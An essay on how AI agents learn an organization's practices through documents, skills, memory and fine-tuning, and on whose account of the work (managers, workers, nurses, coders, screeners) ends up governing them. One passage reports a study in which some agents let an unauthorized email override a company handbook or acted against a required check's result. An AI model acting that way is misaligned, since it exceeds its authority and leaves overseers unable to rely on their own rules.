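# Whose Account of the Work an AI Agent Learns from an Organization

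## How an AI agent learns a workplace, and why accounts of the same work differ

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps with limited supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Companies use agents to check invoices, answer customers, manage access to computer accounts and write software. The model provides general knowledge of such tasks, but the agent needs another source for details specific to an organization, such as its approval limits, its habits with difficult suppliers and the name of the person who handles exceptions.

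An AI agent gets someone's account of the work, which describes what a job consists of, why people do it that way and what counts as doing it well, as seen from that person's position in the organization. A head of procurement, a clerk who matches invoices and a union representative could all describe invoice matching truthfully and still describe rather different jobs.

A new employee meets several of these accounts in the first weeks and learns, partly by asking and partly by making mistakes, which one applies where. Agents have no such period. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) argues that prompts, stored memory, tools, permissions and traces (recorded sequences of earlier actions) do for agents what trust, identity and obligation do for people. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) draws on a deployment at Yahoo to argue that knowledge outside the model's context window,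 the limited text it can work on at one time, effectively does not exist for the agent. This is slightly too strong, because the model also retains knowledge from training, but it holds for conventions that never appeared in any public text.

### How an organization's practices reach the agent

AI agents most commonly learn about a workplace through document lookup. When a request arrives, software searches the organization's files for passages that resemble it and places them in the model's context. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge between colleagues' AI assistants, notes that such assistants already search wikis, code, project trackers and communication platforms, but mostly miss the knowledge that people pass directly to one another.

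Lookup works well when one document holds the answer. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an invoice does not match its purchase order and no single document covers how to resolve it. The process diagram calls for a clarification step. The standard operating procedure (SOP), the written instructions for the task, lets staff accept price differences below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers. Procurement policy requires every deviation on medical equipment to go to compliance, whatever the amount. A help article explains that at one subsidiary the responsible specialist depends on the plant, not the product. Past cases may show that experts have an established way of resolving this mismatch. Kirchdorfer and colleagues warn that different agents searching these sources may retrieve different passages,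 miss a rule that applies across departments, or rely on an outdated one. They want named people to be responsible for each rule and to settle conflicts between sources.

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, examples and scripts, prepared in advance, that the agent reads when it meets a certain kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. At the start the agent has only the name and a short description of each installed skill. It opens the full instructions if the task seems to match, and opens any further files only as it needs them. A good skill with a poor description may therefore go unread. The documentation for Agent Skills, now an open standard, presents the format as a way to give agents company- and team-specific context. Yahoo's engineers had 87 such skills in the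 deployment that Bakal reports.

People write skills, but models increasingly write them too, from traces of earlier work. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much depends on what the skill-writing model sees. The study used tasks that an agent without skills completed in three to seven of ten attempts, and gave the model three successful and two failed runs of each. In one condition, labels showed which runs had succeeded, and in the other, the same runs had no labels. On enterprise support tasks with a baseline success rate of 48.9%, skills written as step-by-step plans added 3.8 percentage points with labels and 1.0 without, and the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. On a second set of tasks, in banking, law and consulting, the labels made almost no difference. These effects are modest, but a label still reflects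 someone's standard of success. In the support tasks, a run counted as a success only if the records it left matched a prepared correct state, so a correct decision entered in a nonstandard way counted as a failure.

Memory consists of notes from the agent's own past work. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an IBM system in which software extracts one to three short instructions from each completed run and later gives some or all of them back to the agent. Several agents can also share a memory. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports on one that selected teams at the software company SAP use. By July 22, 2026, it had processed 900 lessons contributed with users' approval, and 483 of them had produced at least one stored memory. The curation step left out the other 417, nearly half, so the choice of criteria affects what the organization's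 agents will know.

How much the content of memory affects behaviour is less clear. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulated firms staffed entirely by AI agents. Three firms stored lessons about technology and markets, and remade their business at every technological transition. A fourth stored only lessons about how to test ideas. It kept its name for six eras and changed its business three times, each time as an extension of the same method. Four simulated firms are weak evidence, and whatever led a firm to write one kind of lesson may also have led it to behave as it did. Still, the pattern is consistent with Liu's warning that whatever goes into an agent's memory may become its lasting picture of the facts.

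Unlike all of these, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It does this by training the model further on the organization's own data, such as resolved tickets or past correspondence.

### A rule in a file and a pattern in the model

The documents an agent looks up, its skills and its memory notes are all text, so a manager can open the SOP, find the EUR 250 limit, ask who set it and lower it to EUR 100. Kang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer skills in enterprises, since people can inspect and reverse their influence. Fine-tuning doesn't produce a line of text that a manager can find and edit. If the past cases show clerks letting small overcharges through, the model may learn to do the same, even though no document permits it. This difference matters most when someone later wants to find where a habit came from and remove it.

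A small experiment with recipes shows that a model can learn to follow a general rule without being able to state it, which is what an auditor would ask it to do. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recipes in which a script had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The prompts never mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of the model's ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Yet when Agarwal asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. Adding 20 examples in which the model described its own rule did not help. The model was better at describing what it would do for a particular dish, and its answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its actual recipes with 88% accuracy.

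Special tools recover some of this. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The add-on detected all seven behaviours the researchers had implanted. It also produced some false descriptions, though about half as many as the closest earlier method.

People can inspect and correct a written rule, but an agent may not follow it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine office tasks under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of thirty model configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Some agents let an email override the handbook, though the sender had no authority to do so. Others ran a required check and then acted against the result.

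The boundary between written skills and model parameters may also blur. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes converting frequently used skills into plug-in parameters and keeping rare or fast-changing ones as text. The original text of a converted skill could then be kept as a record of what its author intended, but someone would have to check that the parameters still matched it.

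### Why one job yields several accounts

Much of the disagreement comes from people's distance from the work. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) distinguishes work as imagined, the assumptions people hold about how work should go, from work as done, how it actually goes in a particular case or as a routine. For example, a bus planner allots two minutes between stops, but the driver waits for a passenger with a pram and makes up the time on an empty stretch of road. The distinction goes back to French ergonomics in the 1950s, before it had its present names.

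People who plan their own day soon notice when the plan fails, and they adjust. Those who plan for others usually work elsewhere and ahead of time, with partial and outdated information and little chance to correct the plan. They also have to imagine the conditions, for example that the equipment works, the staff are present and the supplier has sent the right form. Hollnagel finds that tool designers, production planners and accident investigators all imagine work in this way, so an organization may have more than one official account of the same work.

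Hollnagel sides with neither the plan nor the people doing the work. He rejects the assumption, from the older tradition of scientific management, that the plan is correct and the practice a poorer way of working. He also rejects rewriting the plan to copy the practice, because practice keeps shifting with conditions and resources. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, likewise use the two terms without ranking them. For an agent, this means that frontline workers, the people who do the job, are an indispensable source on what happens, but their accounts do not settle whether the agent should do the same.

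Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because skilled workers also leave things out when they describe their own jobs. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even give a wrong explanation while riding perfectly well. Know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Polanyi's examples go beyond bodily skill to include recognizing a face and diagnosing a disease, where the textbook list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. He argues that instructions succeed to the extent that the pupil's own intelligent effort supplies what the teacher could not say. Workplace manuals depend on the same effort from their readers.

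The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a related but separate point in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), which distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches an opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and recites them correctly, but still plays badly. The expert can put his advice into words, but the opponent cannot use it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would not help, since the opponent would have to apply that one too. Philosophers still argue about the distinction; Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there are two types of knowledge.

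*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports a parallel in language models. A model trained on the statement of a hidden rule recited the rule perfectly but classified new cases at chance, scoring 0.50 where 1 is perfect. Training on behaviour that followed the rule raised the score to 0.86, close to the experiment's ceiling of 0.88. This doesn't settle Ryle's argument about people, but it does mean that an agent's ability to repeat a procedure is poor evidence that it can carry the procedure out.

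Finally, people have a stake in what they share about their work. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found in a survey experiment with US full-time workers that people hold back expertise once they know that workplace monitoring can train AI to replicate it. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 professionals to release material from a simulated work task for reuse. Agreement was 97% among those whose material would go to other professionals and 77% among those whose material would go to AI systems. The sample is small, but if people are less willing to share with AI systems, an agent built from volunteered knowledge may miss accounts that differ from the ones it receives.

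### The claim to test, and the sources behind it

The choice of sources may settle which account of the work an agent acts on, often without anyone deliberately choosing that account, though this claim needs testing. An engineer might connect the document store because it is already searchable, or a team might mine the ticket system because the tickets already exist. Both look like technical decisions, but each favors one group's description of the job. The claim may be too strong. In the handbook experiment, agents departed from the source they were supposed to obey, and an organization that assigns owners to its rules, as Kirchdorfer and colleagues recommend, may well choose the account openly.

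Most of the material an agent can learn from was made for other purposes. Managers and compliance specialists write manuals to set out how the work should be done and to show auditors that rules exist. Workers and their software produce records, such as logs, tickets and case files, to move each case along and to account for it afterwards. Employers and their contractors record screens, calls and manual work for training, for monitoring and, lately, for building AI systems. Researchers, consultants and now chatbots interview workers to capture what the documents leave out. Employers and unions negotiate collective agreements to set pay, conditions and often who may decide what.

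Anyone choosing among these sources, or judging someone else's choice, first needs to find out which accounts of the work exist, and then examine what an agent can learn from each kind of source, including written procedures, logs and case records, recordings of skilled workers, workers' own answers, and collective agreements and established custom. Before automating anything, the organization has to check whether its past practice deserves to continue. It must then decide whose account should govern and what part workers will have in the design. The last step is to test which account the agent actually learned and correct it where necessary.

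## Finding out which accounts of the work exist

When an organization decides to give a task to an agent, it usually already has one description of the task, from whoever proposed the project. The project team may never meet the people who could give other accounts. A useful list of accounts shows who has described the work, from what position, and whose description is still missing.

### Two descriptions of document coding

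In *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (1994), Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, all from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, describe a large law firm where they were designing software for handling paper documents. They entered the firm through its Director of Technology, who introduced them to the attorneys on the technology committee, so their first picture of the work came from people near the top.

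One side of the firm defended companies in lawsuits. A case could involve hundreds of thousands of documents from the client's files, and the firm had to give the relevant ones to the opposing side. Junior attorneys sorted the documents quickly. An office called litigation support then coded each relevant document, recording its type, date and something about its content in a standard form, and built a computer index from these records. The firm used the index to find documents for its own case.

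A senior attorney told the researchers that there were two kinds of coding. Attorneys did "subjective" coding, which marked the legal issues in a document. For "objective" coding, the attorney said, "ideally, you hire chimpanzees" to type in the sender, recipient and date. The attorney repeated this description several times. The researchers never came across anyone doing objective coding during their time with the attorneys.

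They had to ask around to find the coders. A former paralegal supervised an office of temporary workers, many of them with bachelor's degrees. The index needed one entry per document, so the coders first had to work out where each document began and ended in a box of hundreds of sheets. They knew that they could not rely on paper clips, so they read each page closely enough to tell whether it belonged with the pages around it. They also had to choose a date for each document. If someone had written an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder had to pick the date that would best serve an attorney looking for papers on a particular issue.

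The supervisor thought the attorneys underused the database because they did not know what it could do. She also believed the coders knew the papers well enough to take over some of the subjective coding. The researchers saw a good deal of tedium in the attorneys' own work, and the attorneys ruefully admitted it.

While the researchers were designing software for the coders, the Director of Technology called to ask about their progress. He told them that senior management was thinking of closing the coding office and sending the documents to the Philippines to save money. He said the quality would be "guaranteed" but did not explain how. He also asked them not to tell the supervisor, who did not yet know the extent of the plan. The attorney's description made the plan look safe, because a firm can reasonably choose the cheapest typist if coding is only typing. But the firm has more to lose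 by moving the work far from the attorneys if coders must anticipate what attorneys will search for.

The researchers kept the secret and arranged to present their findings to the Director. They first went over their description of the coding with the supervisor so that they would not misrepresent it. The Director and a litigation attorney heard the presentation, and the researchers could only hope it had some influence. The supervisor and her staff, meanwhile, cut their costs by coding straight into the database, and successfully disputed the claims of outside suppliers who said they could do accurate work for much less. The office was still open when Blomberg and colleagues published.

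Their prototype reflected what they had seen. A coder circled names on the paper, software read the marks and filled in part of the form, and the coder checked and corrected the entries next to an image of the page. The software did some of the typing, while the coder still made the judgments. A designer who had only the attorney's description would have had no reason to divide the work this way.

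The study is good evidence that coding took judgment, but weaker evidence about the outsourcing plan, because Blomberg and colleagues report no comparison of error rates between the firm's coders and any outside supplier. They also expected to find hidden skill, since earlier studies of routine work had found it, and they tried to speak partly for the supervisor. Their account also has gaps, because the claim that coders could do more came from the supervisor, and nobody spoke for the people in the Philippines, who would have faced the same undated and unclipped pages.

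### Three questions for each group

A practical way to start a list is to follow one item of work, such as an invoice or a box of papers, from its arrival to the end, and write down everyone who handles it, including temporary staff and contractors. The next step is to add people who describe the work without handling it, such as managers, trainers, software vendors and union representatives. For each group, the list should say what part of the work it sees, what it records, and what it could gain or lose if others saw its work. For the law firm, part of the list might look like this:

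| Group | What it sees | What it records | What it could gain or lose by being seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior attorneys | The case and the search results, but not the coding | The legal issues in a document | Others may notice the tedious parts of their work |
| Junior attorneys | The whole collection, in a fast first sort | Which documents go to the other side | Coders might take over some of their tasks |
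| Supervisor of litigation support | The coding, and how attorneys use the index | The finished database | Recognition for her office, or a comparison with cheaper suppliers |
| Coders | The relevant documents, page by page | Type, date, names and a description | Credit for their judgment, or the loss of their jobs |
| Possible coders in the Philippines | Unknown | Data to send back to the firm | Unknown |

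The bottom row is almost empty, which shows whoever makes the list where to ask next. The senior attorneys in the top row had the most authority but the least direct knowledge of coding, so the list should mark which descriptions are first-hand. Where two accounts conflict, the list should keep both and state the disagreement as a question someone could check by watching the work, such as whether coders ever have to choose between dates.

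Suchman returned to this case in *Making Work Visible* (1995). According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, she argued that the distance that leads people to simplify or stereotype others' work can come from the organization chart, social position, or the boundary between a technology's designers and its users. Watching the work does not always remove this distance, since viewers misread even video recordings in ways that confirm the existing hierarchy.

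Suchman also gives a reason to ask who else reads a group's records. Airline ground staff track planes to coordinate with one another, and managers use the same tracking to evaluate the staff. The staff have some leeway in reconciling the schedule with what it takes to get a plane off the ground. Closer tracking can reduce that leeway, so they have a reason to be careful about what they enter.

### Work that others do not notice

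The coders were easy to miss because the attorneys saw only their results. Invisible work is work that other people do not see, or see without counting it as work. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People recognize work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, that depend on the setting.

Star and Strauss describe a convent whose nuns pray for sick people at the request of outsiders. There is always a waiting list, and the convent values a bedridden nun with a clear mind because she can shorten it. Elsewhere, people might see her as an old woman with nothing to do. An efficiency consultant can similarly mistake secretaries' chat for idleness, though what they tell each other about their bosses may smooth the bosses' dealings and help an unusual request go through quickly.

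Sometimes people see the result of work and overlook the worker. The sociologist Judith Rollins took jobs as a maid and found that one family talked in front of her as if she were not there. Another domestic worker in her study had written a book of recipes and decorating ideas from her many years on the job. Her employer borrowed this written account of the work as the job was ending, then said it was lost. The worker suspected that her employer had got rid of it on purpose.

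In other cases people can see the worker but overlook the work. Much of this is articulation work, which means fitting tasks together and getting them back on track when something unexpected happens. If the host of a talk has forgotten to order a projector, somebody has to print handouts in a hurry. A process chart drawn up in advance has no box for this, because nobody expected the mishap. Somebody would still have to do such work if an agent were built from the chart. Star and Strauss expect work that a system leaves out to move elsewhere, often to other workers.

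People with high status do invisible work too. At the law firm, an attorney whom Blomberg and colleagues call M kept a cabinet of model contracts. Colleagues asked him for a suitable one, and he could tell them, for example, that a certain agreement protected the lender well. Junior attorneys also learned other things about the deal from these conversations. The researchers scanned 862 of M's documents, about a quarter of the cabinet, into a searchable prototype, but wondered whether the files would lose some of their value to others once people could find them without asking M. An agent that searched the same cabinet would find the contract but not M's reason for recommending it.

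*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998) distinguishes four kinds of invisible work, each a place to look for missing rows in the list. Some work happens out of sight, like much of what reference librarians do. Managers may class other work as routine even though it requires problem solving. Some workers, such as domestic staff, go unnoticed themselves. And informal conversations or open-ended meetings may keep a workplace running without appearing in anyone's job description.

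Michael Muller's study of directory assistance operators at the phone company US West provides some evidence of the harm a missing account can do. The operators often helped callers with poorly formed requests work out what they needed, but managers thought of the work as a series of standard calls. Nardi reports that this idea had led to a poor design for a partly automated system. Muller and his colleagues redesigned the system after studying the operators' work, and the new version did measurably better than the first prototype on time per inquiry and on acceptance by customers and operators. The operators contributed their knowledge through a joint design method, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better description of the work and how much came from involving the operators.

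### What nurses could gain and lose

A group may want others to see its work and still fear the consequences. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, describes how American nurses dealt with this problem. Once a patient had left, hospitals destroyed the nursing records first, and they often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. Nurses sometimes made their own work less visible. Few wrote care plans, although the hospital accrediting body required them, and some asked whether they were supposed to neglect patients in order to write about them.

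Researchers at the University of Iowa set out to create the Nursing Interventions Classification, a standard vocabulary for what nurses do. More than 300 nurses and nursing researchers helped to develop it, according to Star and Strauss, who draw on a study by Star, Bowker and Stefan Timmermans. The original version had 336 interventions, each with a name, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. One of them, "cough enhancement", covers activities that help a patient's breathing. Another is humor, though it is hard to say when humor counts as an intervention.

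The classification gave nurses a way to compare their work across hospitals, study its results and show what it cost. The National Library of Medicine gave it some recognition by including it in its thesaurus of medical language. Bowker and colleagues argue that work missing from large information systems is at a serious disadvantage because nobody can evaluate or reward it. But once a hospital can see nursing as a list of separate tasks, it can also monitor nurses more closely or give the tasks that look unskilled to cheaper staff. The Iowa team responded by standardizing the interventions and leaving the detailed activities open. Star and Strauss say that recording that a nurse sat with a dying patient is very different from specifying what the nurse should say.

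Not all nurses agreed with this account of nursing. The Iowa team set aside older theories of the profession, and a critic, William Cody, objected that the team was making the language of one school the standard for everyone. Nurses at a test site said they felt they had gone from experts to novices. The team also left out leech therapy at first, despite research supporting it, because critics might have used its medieval associations against the classification. So a list with a single row for "nurses" would hide the difference between the researchers who wrote the classification and the staff who had to use it on the ward.

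The gaps in such a system become hard to find once a hospital has adopted it. Bowker and colleagues point out that anyone trying to show that the classification omits something needs records of it, but the records contain only what the classification has a place for. The Iowa team also suspected that some nurses picked from the options on the screen without searching for the term that fitted best. An agent that learned nursing from these records would learn the available terms and find little evidence of anything else.

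Bowker and colleagues mostly document the designers' and nurses' hopes and fears, not what hospitals later did with the data, and they say the drawbacks of visibility are uncertain. Giving nurses more to do does not by itself make their work visible. In *Making the invisible visible*, Olive, Gastaldi and Radaelli observe that nurses usually receive new organizing tasks when digital technology arrives, but that their roles do not always improve, especially when others underestimate this work.

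### How AI developers rank the accounts

The people who build an AI system also decide which descriptions of the work to trust, and they may be used to describing work incompletely. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, whose work Nardi summarizes, found that AI researchers described their own jobs as programming and system design but omitted the meetings and conversations their projects depended on.

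For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers relied on experts such as farmers and radiologists to help create datasets, but treated them as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardized tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts' work practices and described the experts as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant. They then tried to improve the data by disciplining the experts.

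A developer who believes this has little reason to ask whether the form was wrong. If a farmer leaves a field blank because the question makes no sense for that crop, the developer is likely to see carelessness. The interviews are strong evidence of how these developers thought, but they cannot show how often the experts were careless or how the experts would have explained the same data. They are also weak evidence about developers in richer settings. Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when people are believed less than they should be because of who they are.

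Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, describe how such judgments can reinforce themselves. They studied social work, home care and school teaching in the United States. Most workers in these fields are women, and the researchers argue that others undervalue their expertise. They identify six linked failures. AI developers misunderstand the workers' expertise, put managers' needs before theirs, and leave them out of the design. Evaluators then test the tool in a way that favors it. Workers have to use it anyway, and they get the blame when it disappoints.

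The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows how these connect. A child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania introduced it to help the social workers who screen reports of possible child mistreatment. It uses a family's government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Its developers had no direct measure of mistreatment, so they trained it to predict whether the child would be placed outside the home within two years.

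This target did not match the screeners' job, because their training and the law required them to assess immediate danger to the child. The developers consulted academics in social work, but collected the screeners' views only after building the model, through narrow surveys that checked whether the screeners had understood a short training. The agency had asked for a tool to make decisions more efficient, but the screeners said that help making sense of the evidence in a case would have been more useful.

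Managers then compared how well the screeners and the tool predicted the two-year outcome, and used the comparison to justify deploying the tool. By this measure, a screener who correctly judged that a child was in no immediate danger could appear wrong if the authorities removed the child a year later. The outcomes that evaluators treated as correct thus came from the developers' account of the job.

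The screeners had to use the tool, and the agency expected them not to disagree with it too often. Some feared for their jobs, so they limited how often they disagreed. When they sent feedback about a score, they tended to get an explanation of why the score was right. One worker told the researchers, "The input does not feel like a two-way street." Complaints that might have revealed the mismatch were taken as further evidence that screeners did not understand algorithms.

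Home care aides and teachers show different parts of the pattern. A nurse said that when something changes, home care aides "notice but are not taken seriously". A 2022 literature review found only nine studies that offered technology to support these aides, and in seven of them the aides were one of several user groups. In schools, AI tutors let pupils work at their own pace, but teachers had to keep the class roughly together for discussion. Some teachers gave up on the software, and commentators have often blamed such failures on teachers' lack of skill or interest.

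Kawakami and colleagues contrast these workers with judges, who can ignore a risk score without fear for their jobs, and with doctors. Developers also built early tools for doctors without consulting them. But doctors could refuse to use the tools, and Kawakami and colleagues argue that this pushed developers to find out what doctors needed. So low status may matter more when users try to get a tool changed, and may not explain why the first version is poor.

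This explanation is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it. Kawakami and colleagues developed the six failures from a focused literature review and their own fieldwork, and much of the Allegheny evidence comes from earlier studies by members of the same team. Because these cases helped produce the theory, they cannot also confirm it. The review does not estimate how common the pattern is or show whether the tool's recommendations were better or worse for children. It also cannot separate an occupation's low standing from other causes, such as staff shortages or the way public agencies buy software. Its evidence is strongest on a narrower point, that the screeners had an account of their work that conflicted with the tool's target, and that the developers could have learned of that account before building anything.

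### Reaching the people who are missing

A project team usually reaches workers through their managers, as the Xerox researchers did at the law firm. Kawakami and colleagues warn that this can give managers too much influence over the research and design. They recommend paying for workers' time and working with unions and worker advocates. Whoever makes the list should decide beforehand what will happen to the answers, since the call about the Philippines came when the Xerox researchers were already well into their work with the coders.

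Some groups will prefer to say little. Star and Strauss give the example of nurses and teachers who keep parts of their work out of sight to protect their view of the whole patient or pupil from bureaucratic measures. An analyst who pries into such practices may violate the workers' autonomy, or may fail to learn how they do the work. The list can record that such a group has an account and has chosen not to give it.

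## Learning from written procedures

Manuals and standard operating procedures are often the first material a company gives an agent, because they already exist as text and somebody has approved them. What an agent can learn from them depends on why people wrote them and what they expected readers to know.

### What procedures are for

The most obvious purpose of a written procedure is instruction, and writers keep procedures short so that people will read them. How much they leave out varies. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) compares two American procedures for registering patients. One is seven pages long and leaves little unclear. The other is three pages long, and two of its steps call for verifying the patient's insurance without explaining how to do it or why it has to happen twice, which an experienced receptionist would probably know.

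Procedures also give auditors a standard to check records against. After an accident or a complaint, an employer can use the manual in its legal defence to show that it had instructed staff properly. The manual's writer may therefore include steps that nobody expects staff to complete on a busy day, because leaving them out of the manual would look worse in court. An agent that reads the manual usually cannot tell these steps from the ones people rely on.

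Still, written procedures have advantages as a source besides being easy to inspect and edit. Someone with authority has approved them, which is rarely true of the habits recorded in old tickets (though an unwritten custom can also bind an employer). Workers, unions and regulators can read the same text as the agent and object to a particular line.

A readable procedure also makes some faults easy to find. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave agents procedures one step at a time and recorded each step. On a customer-service procedure, agents did 14 percentage points worse this way than with the whole text. The records showed that agents had to check whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. A second AI agent swapped the two checks within a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

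### An overdue invoice

Lucy Suchman, in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), argued that a procedure does not include the work of applying it. Designers of office software at the time tended to see clerical work as carrying out a fixed series of steps. To learn what a procedure meant to the people who used it, Suchman recorded conversations in an accounting office that paid suppliers for several sites of a large corporation.

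The written procedure for paying a supplier had seven steps. The purchasing office sent copies of a purchase order to the supplier, the receiving department and accounting. Accounting filed its copy. As goods arrived, the receiving department marked them off on a list and sent accounting a copy. The supplier's invoice came by mail, and a clerk matched it with the purchase order and the receiving list. She then checked prices, quantities, tax and account numbers. If everything agreed, the payment could go ahead. After payment, the papers went into the paid file behind a copy of the check.

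The case Suchman describes began with an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving list showed that all eight items had arrived, but the paid file held invoices only for items 3 and 8. That left six items apparently unpaid, yet the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the whole order. The clerk and her supervisor concluded that there must be a record of another payment.

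The supervisor started going through the folder of past payments, and the clerk went back to the papers they already had. Someone at the supplier had told the clerk that the overdue invoice was the third for this order, and she could already account for the other two, so perhaps no further bill existed. Then she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was marked page 2 and that page 1 was missing. The $117 tax on page 2 did not fit the price of item 8 alone, and two packing slips attached to the receiving list showed that items 1, 2, 4 and 5 had arrived with it. The missing page must have covered those four items, and the office had already paid for them.

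The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page 1. According to Suchman, the office made such payments as though the record were complete, then added the missing documents. She did not regard this as faking. Auditors might read the files at any time, so the staff had to produce a record that would show a stranger that the payment was proper. The procedure described the intended result, and the staff had to work out how to reach it.

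The finished file would therefore look much like one for an order that had gone smoothly. An agent that learned from the seven steps would know what a complete file contains, but not what to do when a page was missing or how much evidence justified paying.

Suchman called her study suggestive, and it rests on a single case. She also wrote that fully automating such work was neither possible nor desirable. The claim that it is impossible looks weaker now, because a current agent could search the folder, notice the page number, check the tax and write to the supplier. But her point about the procedure does not depend on what machines can do. Even a very capable agent would have to look beyond the seven steps to learn when to pay.

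### Working to rule

Workers sometimes protest by exploiting the gap between a procedure and the job. In a work-to-rule action, they do only what the rules require. James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes Paris taxi drivers who brought traffic to a standstill by obeying the entire traffic code. He also describes workers at the machinery maker Caterpillar who went back to the engineers' official procedures and gave up the faster methods they had developed on the job. The tactic is hard to punish because the workers are obeying the rules.

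These actions probably exaggerate how bad the rules are, since protesters can choose the slowest reading of each one. An agent has no grievance and would usually choose a more helpful reading. But the tactic could not work unless normal output depended on things the rules leave out, including knowing which rules to relax and when. An agent with only the manual lacks this knowledge, even when it chooses the more helpful reading.

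Designers can also make an agent follow a procedure exactly. In the experiments by Schabert and Peters, agents that received one step at a time could not look ahead or make up for a mistake in the procedure. This helped where agents had been skipping steps. On a procedure for detecting faked web traffic, the share of tasks they got right while following the process rose by an average of 39.8 points. But it could hurt performance on procedures with many branches, such as one for classifying videos, where the same measure fell by 21.6 points. Schabert and Peters compare this with strict checklists for people, which make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist itself.

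### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

Software can impose a planner's account of the work on a whole organization at once. Until October 1992, staff in the London Ambulance Service's control room wrote emergency calls on paper forms, and allocators chose an ambulance using radio reports and their own knowledge of the crews and the city. The new software chose one using data on each vehicle's position and status.

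The service put the system into full use on October 26. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, over the next 48 hours some calls disappeared, others went to an answering machine, and more than one ambulance went to the same incident while some took several hours to arrive. The system failed again on November 4, and the operators went back to pen and paper.

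The official investigation led to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, the inquiry's three members were the head of another ambulance service, a computer specialist and a former chief conciliator from ACAS, the public body that helps to settle labor disputes. Their remit covered good working relationships as well as the computer system.

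The inquiry found different causes for the October and November failures, according to BTW Media's summary of its findings. On the first two days, in October, the computer did not fail in a narrow technical sense. The service was using unfinished software that nobody had tested under a full load. Data on the ambulances' position and status was unreliable, radio communication was limited, and staff had received inconsistent training. The new control room had also removed the paper and the familiar ways people used to correct mistakes. On November 4, a minor programming error crashed the system.

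The designers saw dispatch as a planner would, which explains much of what happened in October. Their design depended on accurate data about the ambulances, which crews and radios did not reliably supply. With paper forms, an allocator who doubted a report could radio the crew, or might notice that two forms described the same accident. The designers kept the step of choosing an ambulance but left out much of the checking that had made the choice safe.

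But this view does not explain the November crash, which was caused by a software fault. It also does not explain all of the problems in October, since unfinished software and limited radio capacity would have harmed even a system designed from close study of the control room. Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told Parliament that the report had found failures on all sides, according to Hansard (1993). Because the service changed so much at once, it is hard to know how much each cause contributed.

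Some of the problems were known in advance. The catalogue entry for Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) records that Page, who led the inquiry, criticized managers for not listening to what staff had observed. He wanted services to introduce such systems in phases and in partnership with staff. A phased start would also have given managers a chance to learn which of the planners' assumptions were wrong while the paper system was still in place.

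### A $250 approval limit

Developers today face the same gap when they turn a procedure into an agent skill. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Japan, uses a short, two-step expense procedure as its example. The employee confirms that the expense is under the $250 threshold, since the procedure doesn't cover anything over it, and then asks the manager of the purchasing department for approval.

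The wording does not cover an expense of exactly $250, and it leaves out where an agent can find the manager's contact details and which software to use for the request. A model turned this text into a skill in which the agent asks the employee for the item, the cost and the name of a manager. A developer then had to decide whether the limit included $250 and connect the agent to the personnel system so that it could look up the manager's email address.

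If the company later raises the limit to $300, someone may generate the skill again from the new procedure, and the developer's corrections disappear. Nakayama and colleagues therefore store the corrections separately from the skill. They add clarifications (such as the exact limit), exceptions and business rules to the SOP, and put technical details in a document of what they call contextual knowledge. A new skill can then draw on both.

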